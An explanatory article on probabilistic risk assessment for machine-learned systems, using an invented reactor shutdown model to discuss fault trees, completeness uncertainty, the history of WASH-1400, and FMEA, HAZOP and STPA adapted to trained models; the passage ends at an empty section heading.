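# Probabilistic risk assessment of machine-learned systems when the list of hazards is incomplete

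## What probabilistic risk assessment calculates

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the risk of a complicated technical system from a list of accidents it could have. Analysts estimate how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do, then combine the results. Nuclear regulators have used PRA the longest, and space agencies and the chemical industry use it too. The calculation omits any accident the analysts did not think of or chose to leave out. Engineers have argued about this gap since the 1970s, mostly over reactors built from pumps, valves and relays. In a machine-learned system, at least one function is performed by a trained model, a program whose behavior comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written rules. The gap is harder to judge in these systems because a trained model can fail in ways nobody listed, and several copies of one model can fail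 together.

### Three questions and a list

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has since adopted this definition, according to *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class* (Siu, 2021), a seminar for the commission's staff.

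For a single scenario, the three answers form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ): a description of the scenario, its probability and the damage it does. Risk is then the whole set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick wrote that if this table holds "all the scenarios we can think of", then the table is the risk. They disliked the more familiar formula, probability times consequence, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would call them the same risk.

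Often the question is narrower: how frequently should anyone expect one particular kind of accident? In nuclear work that is usually the core damage frequency, the expected number of reactor core damage accidents per reactor per year. Analysts then add up the frequencies fᵢ of the scenarios that end in that accident, taking care that the scenarios don't overlap:

F = Σ fᵢ, for i from 1 to N.

The sum covers only the N listed scenarios, so an unlisted scenario contributes zero to F, whatever its real frequency. Since no term can be negative, F is a lower bound on the true frequency if the listed terms are right. Analysts often use pessimistic numbers, so a published total can still exceed the true frequency even when scenarios are missing. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching into his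 mailbox was risky, he would have said of course not, because his list of scenarios didn't include a snake.

### An invented example: two copies and a backup

Probabilistic risk assessment is unnecessary where accidents are common enough to count, as car crashes are. Reactor accidents are too rare for that, as Siu points out, and the plants differ from one another and change over time. Analysts therefore split an accident into smaller failures, for which they can find data or at least informed opinion, and use logic to combine them.

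This example uses an invented reactor and invented numbers throughout. Two redundant channels, A and B, each run a copy of the same trained model, which reads the sensors and must order a shutdown when the reactor needs one. An order from either channel is enough. If neither channel gives the order, a conventional backup with no trained model tries to shut the reactor down. Each occasion when the reactor needs this protection is called a demand, and there is one demand a year. Each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the backup fails on 1 in 100.

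An event tree runs forward in time. It starts from an initiating event (here, the disturbance that creates the demand) and splits into success and failure at each safety function along the way. This one has three paths:

| Path | Frequency per year | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one channel orders the shutdown | 0.999999 | Safe |
| Both channels fail, the backup works | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Safe |
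| Both channels fail, the backup fails | 10⁻⁸ | Accident |

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to whatever could have produced it, through two kinds of gate. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, so if the inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. For two independent inputs with probabilities a and b, that probability is a + b − ab, which is close to a + b when failures are rare.

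The failure to explain here is "neither channel orders a shutdown". It sits on an AND gate with two inputs, the failure of A and the failure of B, so its probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Each channel's failure sits in turn on an OR gate: the electronics break, or the model takes a dangerous state for a normal one. (The 1 in 1,000 covers both.) If all the failures are independent, the accident frequency is

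1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ a year,

or one accident in a hundred million years. Independence is a bold thing to assume of two copies of one model.

A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave a combination that is no longer enough. At the level of whole channels, the invented reactor has just one minimal cut set, {A fails, B fails, backup fails}. Expanding the two OR gates gives four, since either cause in A can pair with either cause in B. Analysts multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the results, which reduces a diagram with thousands of branches to a sum.

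Short cut sets tend to contribute the most to that sum, so omitting one causes the largest error. The tree above ends at the order to shut down and doesn't include whether the control rods then move. Suppose they stick on 1 demand in 100,000. Then {rods stick} is a cut set with a single member and a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, a thousand times the calculated total, and no one could have detected the omission from the original arithmetic.

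Real trees also leave things out on purpose. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, estimated that a real plant has perhaps billions of logical paths, and they described every practical method as a way of selecting a subset small enough to handle. They also noted that yes-or-no gates represent some failures badly. A valve may leak rather than open or close, and fires vary in size. A shutdown order that arrives slightly late is similarly hard to represent with a yes-or-no gate.

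### Randomness and lack of knowledge

To help analysts judge how far to trust a number like the 10⁻⁸, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), an NRC document also known as NUREG-1855, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the events. Nobody can predict on which demand the backup will be broken, and more study of the system won't change that. The frequencies in a PRA already express this randomness. Epistemic uncertainty is the analysts' lack of knowledge about whether their model represents the plant, and the guidance divides it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

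Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the input numbers. If the 1 in 1,000 comes from a single failure in 1,000 test demands, the true rate could easily be three times higher, or much lower. Analysts therefore put a probability distribution on the rate and carry it through the trees. In the two-channel example, both channels run the same model and share one unknown rate p, so the calculation needs the average of p², not the square of the average, which is smaller. If the analysts' belief about p follows an exponential distribution with mean 10⁻³ (roughly what one failure in 1,000 trials supports), the average of p² is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the accident frequency doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It appears even if the channels, given their shared rate, fail independently on every demand.

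Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to model something, none is clearly more correct, and the choice affects the result. NUREG-1855 gives digital instrumentation and control as one example, because nobody fully understands how it fails. In the invented reactor, "fails on 1 demand in 1,000" is a modeling choice. It treats failure as random on each demand, whereas a trained model may give the same wrong output every time it receives the same input. Another analyst might make the failure rate depend on the type of disturbance and get a different total. Analysts usually pick one approach, then rerun the calculation with the alternatives to see whether the decision would change.

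Completeness uncertainty comes from risk contributors that the PRA does not account for. Analysts know about some of these. A plant may have no earthquake study, its owner may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown, or there may be no agreed method for modeling the effects of ageing or of a badly run organization. The sticking control rods are also a known omission now that someone has mentioned them. Analysts can deal with a known omission by extending the model or by doing a bounding calculation, in which they assume the worst plausible numbers and show that the contribution is still small.

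None of that works on an omission that nobody has recognized, because there is nothing to quantify. Drouin and colleagues say so, and leave unknown contributors to other protections, such as safety margins. Their classification is slightly inconsistent, since their examples of "known" omissions include phenomena whose existence nobody has recognized, but a workable test is whether anyone can name the omission. An unlisted cause is a failure cause that nobody can name and that the assessment therefore does not model.

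### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

People wanted such numbers long before they could produce believable ones. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, proposed calculating the probability of disaster from chains of small malfunctions. The company's staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and by 1964 they conceded that the effort had not worked (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Soon afterwards a contractor estimated the frequency of a catastrophic reactor accident for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies an average wait of about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission did not believe the estimate, and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause.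 The invented reactor's 10⁻⁸ also falls in that range because its calculation assumed independence.

The nuclear industry adopted fault trees in the 1960s from aerospace, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, was the first full-scope PRA. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people over three years, for about four million dollars. They analyzed two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred. The summary put the annual chance that a person living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, and it gave the study's probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction.

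After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis and colleagues accepted the method. They argued that it made no sense to call event trees and fault trees fundamentally flawed, since these methods just implement logic, and that with adequate data they were the best tool available. But the group thought the results were stated too confidently. They could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident and handling common-cause failures poorly. They were certain that the error bounds, a factor of 5, were too narrow, but they had no better figure to offer.

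Critics were especially scornful of how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighboring control rods would all fail. A single rod failed with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, so the probability of all three failing is 10⁻¹² if rods fail independently and 10⁻⁶ if one failure in a hundred also disables the other two. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean, 10⁻⁹, which follows from assuming a lognormal distribution between them. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a normal distribution would have given something close to 10⁻⁶, so the arbitrary choice of distribution had changed the result by a factor of several hundred. They advised analysts to publish only bounds in such cases.

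Even the study's defenders agreed that its error bounds were too narrow. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. In response to the Lewis Committee's review, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The statement also supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use it to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they were not to make the study's probabilities the principal basis for a regulatory decision.

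The Lewis group was divided over completeness. Its members agreed that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete. They asked for reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, and they counted an omission as significant if it changed the total risk by a factor of two or more. In three years nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the study's estimate. Operating experience reassured some members. They reasoned that forerunners of any important unlisted accident should have begun to appear after several hundred reactor-years, and none had, with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Others admitted to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, doubted that anyone could show that the total risk from known and unknown sequences in such a complex machine is well below the limit set by operating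 experience.

Kaplan and Garrick later agreed with critics that every list of scenarios is finite, and proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability. But they denied that this gap counted against reactors, because the risk analysis of any alternative would have the same limitation. Their reply seems incomplete, because it holds only if the alternatives have gaps of similar size. A technology used for decades has presumably shown more of its failure modes than a new one.

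The study's list of accident sequences has held up well. The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, two months after the policy statement, began with a pump failure in the secondary cooling system and became a small loss-of-coolant accident when a relief valve failed to close. Rasmussen's team had already identified small losses of coolant as important. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the Lewis group, thought forty years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences. But the list was for water-cooled reactors, and the people who drew it up could go through the plant's design valve by valve and ask how each part might fail, which can't be done with a trained model.

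## Which failures of a trained model can be listed

An analyst who checks a reactor valve by valve has a drawing that shows where each valve is and a document that states what it is for. A trained model comes with neither. The many numbers that determine its behavior are components in a sense, but an automatic procedure set them, and no engineer assigned any of them a purpose.

Some researchers have treated the components as parts anyway. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) describes switching off single neurons, the small computing units of a neural network, in a language model adapted to reactor safety. With one neuron off, the model wrote "Bushel-Wall Reactor", presumably for "boiling water reactor". This shows that individual neurons can matter, but it's a poor guide to how such models fail in service, because when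 a trained model gives a wrong answer, every neuron is usually working as it did during testing.

### Why the usual analysis stalls

The London safety consultancy Adelard thinks that a trained model's opacity and complexity undermine any claim to have identified all the hazards. It discusses this problem at length in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

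Analysts can't list every way a trained model could fail, partly because nobody has fully specified what the model should do. Engineers tend to use trained models for tasks where they can't write down the right output for every input. If they could, as Adelard points out, ordinary software would probably work. The written requirement is therefore loose, such as "identify the people in this image", and the training data act as the real specification. Analysts also can't trace a wrong output back through the model to a defect, as they could with a circuit diagram.

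Testing can't complete the list of failures, because there are too many possible inputs. Suppose the shutdown model in the invented reactor reads 20 sensors, uses the last 10 readings from each, and each reading can take 1,024 values. That allows about 10⁶⁰² different inputs. A billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of the inputs are physically impossible, but they can't all be excluded, because a broken sensor can send such readings.

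Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers concentrate on boundary values, such as temperatures just above and just below a limit, and assume predictable behavior in between. Adelard warns that this approach is unsafe for a trained model, because testers may be unable to find the boundaries and errors can occur far from any of them. Developers often split one data set into training and test sets, so any gap in the original data is in both. After retraining, the old test results no longer apply, because even a change in the order of the training data can alter the model significantly. Retraining to fix one error may therefore create others on unrelated inputs.

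Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, and that a safety argument has to rest mainly on the system around it. To guide the analysis of that system, Adelard proposes collecting "AI pathologies", unwanted behaviors such as hallucination (plausible but false output). Each pathology has causes in the data, algorithm or software. Some also have symptoms that an operator could notice, but others have none, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

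To use the known pathologies in a risk assessment, analysts define the system's boundary, then describe the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture and its operators' tasks. They go through each description, using the pathologies as prompts, and record the hazards they find. They also decide what should trigger a fresh analysis, because Adelard expects people to keep discovering new pathologies.

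The catalogue is a sensible way to keep track of past failures, but it mixes different kinds of problem. Hallucination is a type of output, while data drift, which Adelard also counts as a pathology, is a change in the inputs that may produce a wrong output. An analyst who gave each its own term in a PRA could count the same accident twice.

### Four lists instead of one

Adelard says it's often impossible to identify every failure of an AI component. It also says that when a model has only limited control, such as over a single actuator, analysts may be able to gain some confidence that they have listed all its failure modes. These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true because "failure" covers at least four things that an analyst might want to list.

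| List | Question | Example from the invented reactor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure modes | What is wrong with the output? | No shutdown order in a dangerous state |
| Failure causes | What made the model prone to this? | The training data contained no slow leaks |
| Triggering conditions | When does the cause take effect? | A slow leak occurs at low power |
| Consequences | What happens in the surrounding system? | The backup has to shut the reactor down |

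Separating causes from triggers is standard practice for digital equipment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) treats a fault as a state that can go unnoticed in hardware or software. The fault becomes a failure only under certain "activation conditions", such as a burst of data or an unusual combination of signals.

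Nobody can list all the causes and triggers of a trained model's failures. Whether its failure modes can be listed depends on what the model can output.

### The outputs of a shutdown model

At any moment, a channel in the invented reactor either orders a shutdown or doesn't, and the reactor either needs one or doesn't. Of these four combinations, the only failures are a missing order and a needless order. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency likewise classifies failures of a shutdown function as "failure-on-demand" or "spurious actuation". A late order counts as a failure on demand because the function includes a time limit.

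Following the signal through time gives a slightly longer and more useful list. The order may never come, or it may come too late. It may also be intermittent, arriving in time but dropping out before the rods have moved, or needless, coming when the reactor is fine. These four cover every way the signal can fail, however strange the model behind it, because the engineers gave the channel a yes-or-no output.

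For digital safety systems in general, the list is longer. The NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* compares eleven published sets of failure modes and merges them into one set of nine. When the output is yes or no, most of the nine reduce to the four above. A wrong value, for instance, is either a missing order or a needless one. Interference with another system doesn't reduce to any of the four. If both channels shared a computer, model A could overload it and stop channel B's output while A's own output stayed correct. The closed list therefore covers every failure of the output signal, but it covers everything the model can do to the plant only if that signal is the model's only connection to the plant.

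The NRC staff warned that a particular system might have failure modes beyond their nine, and that the set might not help anyone decide whether a system is safe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls its classification complete, but only in the sense that any failure someone postulates will fit into one of the categories. This doesn't guarantee that someone will think of every failure. The categories are also coarse, and may not distinguish an action that comes too early from one that comes too late, although the two can lead to different accidents.

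Liu, Ma and Lane report in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that analysts still don't classify the failure modes of digital control systems consistently, so the problem is not unique to trained models.

A closed list of outputs is still useful, because an event tree can branch on "no order" without anyone knowing why the order was missing. Nuclear PRAs already treat conventional software much like this, typically with a single entry for a software failure that disables all the identical units. But a closed list doesn't give the frequency of each failure. Because the entry "no order, from any cause" covers every cause, its probability has to include causes that nobody knows. The failure may also stay hidden until the order is needed, because an observer who sees only the output can't distinguish "no order" in a dangerous state from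 "no order" in a safe one.

### Advice and agents

The shutdown model's failures are easy to list, but such a model is unusual. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that nuclear plants were using AI only for functions not related to safety. A model that summarizes plant data for the operators seems a more likely early use than one that orders shutdowns.

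Such a model outputs text. Adelard suggests several ways this output could fail, including false information, the omission of something critical, and bias in what the model presents. Reducing the list to "correct" and "incorrect" would make it complete but too coarse for an event tree, where each entry must lead to a definite consequence. "Incorrect" covers both a misspelled pump name and an instruction to close the wrong valve. To split that entry by consequence, an analyst would have to list everything the model might say about the plant.

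Omissions are especially awkward because they can occur even when every sentence in the output is true. For example, a summary of forty alarms might leave out the one for a relief valve stuck open, the kind of failure that mattered at Three Mile Island. The operator has other instruments and may notice, but Adelard asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to do so, particularly if their employer bought the system so that it could employ less skilled staff.

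Designers can make the list of failures complete again by restricting what the model can output, though this gives up some of what made the model attractive. Suppose it may only recommend one of 50 approved procedures, and each situation has exactly one right procedure. Then there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to recommend the wrong one, plus the case where the model recommends nothing. Analyzing all of these cases is tedious but possible.

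An agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, often through software tools. With 20 permitted actions and 30 steps, it has about 10³⁹ possible sequences. Checking the 20 actions one at a time isn't enough, because two harmless actions can be harmful together. For example, opening a drain valve for a test and isolating the make-up water for maintenance are each safe alone, but doing both may empty a tank. If one of the tools runs code that the agent writes, there isn't even a fixed list of single actions.

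Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every possible action sequence of a fully autonomous system, let alone work out which are safe. A monitor that can't judge a plan in advance can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. The remaining option is to limit the agent from outside, for example by enclosing a robot in a space where it can't hurt anyone. A set of permissions can limit a software agent in the same way. With either barrier, the list of failures is complete when analysts have considered everything the barrier lets through, and the barrier needs its own failure analysis.

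### Causes that come from learning

A trained model can fail from any cause that affects the ordinary electronics and software it runs on, and training adds more causes. The cases below that concern the shutdown model are invented, as is the reactor.

Unrepresentative data are probably the most obvious cause of failure. Adelard notes that plant faults make up a very small fraction of real operating data, although the plant often relies most on the safety function during a fault. Ten years of readings at one per second come to about 315 million records. If the reactor had a dozen disturbances in that time, each lasting a minute, only 720 of those records would show a disturbance. Developers can add simulated faults, but every simulator simplifies, and nobody can predict well how a small inaccuracy in the data will affect the trained model.

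Testing won't reveal some labeling errors. Suppose the developers label an old record "dangerous" if the previous protection system ordered a shutdown, and "safe" otherwise. If that system always missed slow leaks, the developers will have labeled them "safe". The new model learns the same mistake, and its wrong answers about slow leaks are scored as correct because the test labels were made the same way.

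The objective, the score that training optimizes, may not match what the engineers want. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a missed shutdown and 1 point for a needless one, and 1 record in 100,000 is dangerous. A model that never orders a shutdown has an average penalty of 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.001. A model that catches every dangerous state but also orders a shutdown on 1 in 100 safe records has an average penalty of about 0.01. Training would favor the first model, whose average penalty is about a tenth as large, even though missed shutdowns are penalized 100 times as heavily as needless ones.

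A model can also rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. Adelard's example is a model meant to detect anomalies in radiograms. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, the model might learn to detect that hospital's name in the image. It would then do well on other images from the same collection but badly on images from elsewhere.

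Operating conditions change after training. A temperature sensor that reads half a degree lower each year will be three degrees low after six years, and by then its reading at a dangerous temperature may match ordinary readings in the training data. Adelard adds that operators who came to trust the model in its first year may keep trusting it after its performance has declined.

Finally, a model can corrupt the data used to train its successor. Suppose the shutdown model correctly stops the reactor at the first sign of a developing leak, and no damage follows. If the developers later retrain it on plant records and label as "safe" any state that no damage followed, the new version learns that early leaks need no shutdown. Adelard mostly assumes that models stop learning once they are in service. This prevents the problem from building up continuously, but it can still arise each time a new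 version is trained.

These six causes are not a complete list, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that a longer list was complete. Analysts can, however, list every step at which a cause could enter: data collection, labeling, the choice of objective, training, installation, operation and retraining. A review can cover all of these steps, though it won't find every defect within them. This approach fails when developers start from a model that another company trained, as they commonly do. They may know little about that model's data or code, and Adelard points out that it could contain a backdoor, accidental or malicious, that makes it misbehave under specific circumstances.

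### Triggers and consequences

Specialists disagree about whether a trained model's failures have a rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that fault trees and similar techniques from hardware safety don't suit AI. Their inventors assumed that parts fail at random, but software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur until someone changes it. Adelard agrees that AI failures are systematic in principle, but finds it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can map the inputs that cause them.

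Suppose the shutdown model misses every slow leak at low power and nothing else. These failures aren't random, but operators don't choose when a slow leak occurs. If 1 in 1,000 demands is a slow leak at low power, the model fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If the plant later runs at low power more often and that share rises to 1 in 50, the failure rate rises twentyfold with no change to the model. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the mix of demands. Khlaaf is right that the rate doesn't help anyone find the defect, but that doesn't mean a fault tree can't use it.

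Nobody can list all the triggers among 10⁶⁰² inputs, but analysts may be able to specify the conditions the model has to handle. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system should behave properly. Completeness would then mean that analysts had examined every type of condition inside the domain, and that something else took over outside it.

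Detecting that an input is outside the domain is harder than describing the domain. A simple program can check that each of 20 sensor readings is within its range, but it can't easily check that the combination of readings resembles the training data. Adelard warns that a monitor trained to do this would share many of the weaknesses of the model it monitors. General-purpose models often have no defined domain, and Khlaaf thinks this makes their risk intractable to evaluate.

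The list of consequences can be complete only relative to a description of the plant. An event tree can follow a missing order through every combination of later successes and failures that the analysts have drawn, but it may still omit effects that depend on how people react. For example, Adelard observes that operators may come to ignore a device that raises too many false alarms. If they respond by switching off a channel, the needless orders have made a missing order more likely. On paper, the only harms from a needless order are the lost electricity and the extra demands that a sudden shutdown makes on other equipment.

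A system can meet its specification and still hurt people, as Khlaaf insists. For example, a shutdown order that is correct for the reactor could cut off a hospital's electricity during a regional power shortage. All four lists start from a wrong output, so none of them would include this case. An analyst would have to find it by starting from the harm and working back.

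## Methods for finding hazards before a system is used

Safety engineers use methods that break the question of what could go wrong into many smaller ones, because simply asking colleagues would mostly turn up accidents that were already on their minds. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a component and works forward to the harm. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from a flow, such as water or data, and is used to examine how it could depart from the design. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a harm, such as a hospital losing its electricity, and works back to its causes.

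### Failure mode and effects analysis

Military engineers were using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) by the 1940s. Analysts start with a list of components and their functions, or of the steps in a process. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. For each function, analysts write down the ways it could fail, the effect and cause of each failure, and any control that would detect it. They score severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". They give priority to the failures with the highest numbers.

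Here are some rows for one channel of the invented reactor, with invented scores:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity × likelihood × detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature sensor | Reads too low | The model sees a cooler reactor | Ageing | 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 |
| Trained model | No order in a dangerous state | The other channel or the backup must act | No slow leaks in the training data | 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 |
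| Trained model | Needless order | Lost electricity | Unusual but safe operating state | 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 |
| Output relay | Sticks | The order never reaches the rods | Corrosion | 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 |

The detection score must rise as a failure gets harder to detect. The 2022 paper reverses this scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect. On that scale, the model's missing order would score 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 and drop from the top of the table to the bottom. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives the scale in the right direction.

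Even with the right scale, the risk priority number is only a ranking, so a PRA can't use it as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence also applies, since a catastrophe scored 10 × 1 × 5 and a nuisance scored 2 × 5 × 5 both come to 50.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tends to miss combinations of failures because analysts fill in its table one row at a time. Two redundant channels get identical rows, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to consider both channels failing at once. Some newer methods are organized around redundancy for this reason. FMEA also has no row for harm that occurs without a failure.

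Khlaaf's objection to hardware techniques also covers FMEA, which engineers intended as part of a broader assessment of the system's behavior. She adds that the design of a trained model determines how it learns but not what it learns. This is a serious problem for the "cause" column, where an entry such as "no slow leaks in the training data" appears only if someone thinks of it. The "effect" column is less affected, because the consequences of a missing order don't depend on why it is missing.

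FMEA can be adapted to machine learning by applying it to the process that produces the model. Rismani and colleagues (2023) examined a text-to-image system, starting with six steps that filter its training data. A filter might do nothing, catch too little, remove too much or do something unintended, and the researchers identified 22 failure modes across the six steps. One was new to them. A filter for non-English text might delete new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, and the finished product would then serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers identified this failure mode without knowing any details of the model.

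The developers of the shutdown model might have a similar step that removes faulty sensor readings from the plant's records. If this step removes too much, it could delete many of the 720 records of real disturbances, because readings during a disturbance also look abnormal.

### Hazard and operability studies

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and notes the attributes of what passes between them, such as amount or timing. They combine each attribute with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to produce possible deviations from the design. For every deviation that could matter, they record the hazard, its causes and ways to mitigate it.

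For the shutdown model, part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings to the model | No | Readings stop, but the old values stay in memory | The model keeps seeing a healthy reactor |
| Readings to the model | Part of | Only 18 of the 20 sensors update | The model receives a combination unlike its training data |
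| Readings to the model | More | Readings arrive twice as often | A slow leak looks half as steep |
| Order to the rods | Late | The order arrives after the time limit | Damage begins before the rods move |

An analyst going through the parts for failures would probably miss the hazard in the "more" row. The model uses the last 10 readings from each sensor. If the plant installs a data logger that records twice as often, 10 readings cover half as much time, so the pressure falls half as far between the first and the last. No part has failed, since each reading is still accurate and the new logger is better than the old one.

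The method depends heavily on the people who use it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results are questionable when the boundary of the study is vague or there are too many or too few guide words, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field. The number of deviations also grows quickly. Six flows with four attributes each and eight guide words make 192 deviations, which a team could work through in a few days. But these form 18,336 pairs, so teams mostly consider deviations one at a time and can miss accidents that require two.

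In HAZOP, a deviation is a departure from what the designers intended. That intention is clear for the flow of readings, which should be complete and on time, but much less clear for a trained model, whose real specification is its training data. HAZOP therefore seems better suited to the connections around a model than to the model itself.

Qi and colleagues tried to extend HAZOP to the inside of a machine-learned system. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. They apply HAZOP to the whole vehicle, to the process of developing the detector, and to the detector's internal layers. They give some guide words new meanings ("less" now means less data) and add others, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. For the whole vehicle, "no action" leads to an erratic path, perhaps because the camera has stopped sending data.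 An acoustic guidance system could then take over. For the development process, "wrong label" leads to low accuracy.

The entries for the internal layers are less useful. One is "wrong extracting", with "wrong outputs" as the result and a wrong setting as the cause, which does little to narrow down what to look for. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to stop before this level if measures at higher levels have dealt with every hazard. They also acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective, and that their method for linking hazards across levels works only when analysts have used the same words.

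### System-theoretic process analysis

In *STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson says STPA has the same goal as any other hazard analysis but a different theory of how accidents happen. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with a description of who or what controls the system, including people and organizations, and work through it in four stages. The main reference is *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

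The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that somebody finds unacceptable. For the invented reactor, these could be radiation injuries, a ruined reactor, and harm to people who lose their electricity. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the reactor is still running when its pressure is over the limit. They negate each hazard to get a constraint that the design must enforce.

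Next they draw the control structure. A controller is anything that gives commands, such as a channel, the operators or the team that retrains the model. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. Every controller also has a process model, its picture of the state of whatever it controls, and this picture can be wrong.

In the third stage, analysts consider how each control action could be unsafe. The action may be missing, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, last too long, or end too soon.

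| Control action | Missing | Harmful when given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel orders a shutdown | The pressure is over its limit | The reactor is safe and the region is short of electricity | The order comes after damage has begun | The order ends before the rods have moved |
| Operators switch off a channel | A faulty channel stays in service | The other channel is already off | They switch it off before telling the control room | It stays off after the repair |
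| Developers install a new model | A known error stays in service | The new version misses slow leaks | Both channels get it before either has tried it in service | Not applicable |

The row for the shutdown order mostly repeats the four ways the output signal can fail. The other rows add more because they cover what the operators and developers do, which a list of the model's outputs would leave out.

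Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios, which explain why a person or machine would take each unsafe action, or why a safe command would have no effect. For example, the operators might believe that channel B is working because its panel light is on, when the light shows only that the channel has power. The usual remedy is to add a requirement, such as one for a light that shows whether the channel can send commands.

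System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) tends to miss hazards that involve anything left out of its control structure diagram. It also treats a trained model as one box, so a scenario may end at "the model's estimate of the reactor's state is wrong", and someone who knows the training data then has to find out why.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI after trying it on three systems: a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators for storyboards. They found that the main steps carried over but needed changes for opaque models and complex outputs. Deciding which losses to prevent can also be harder, because few would dispute that a reactor accident is bad, but people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator.

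Researchers who adapt these methods to machine learning disagree about which to start from. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extension named DeepSTPA and describes STPA as arguably more effective than HAZOP for complex systems. Qi and colleagues chose HAZOP because it is easier to carry out and to explain, which may well be true even if STPA is more effective.

### An accident with nothing broken

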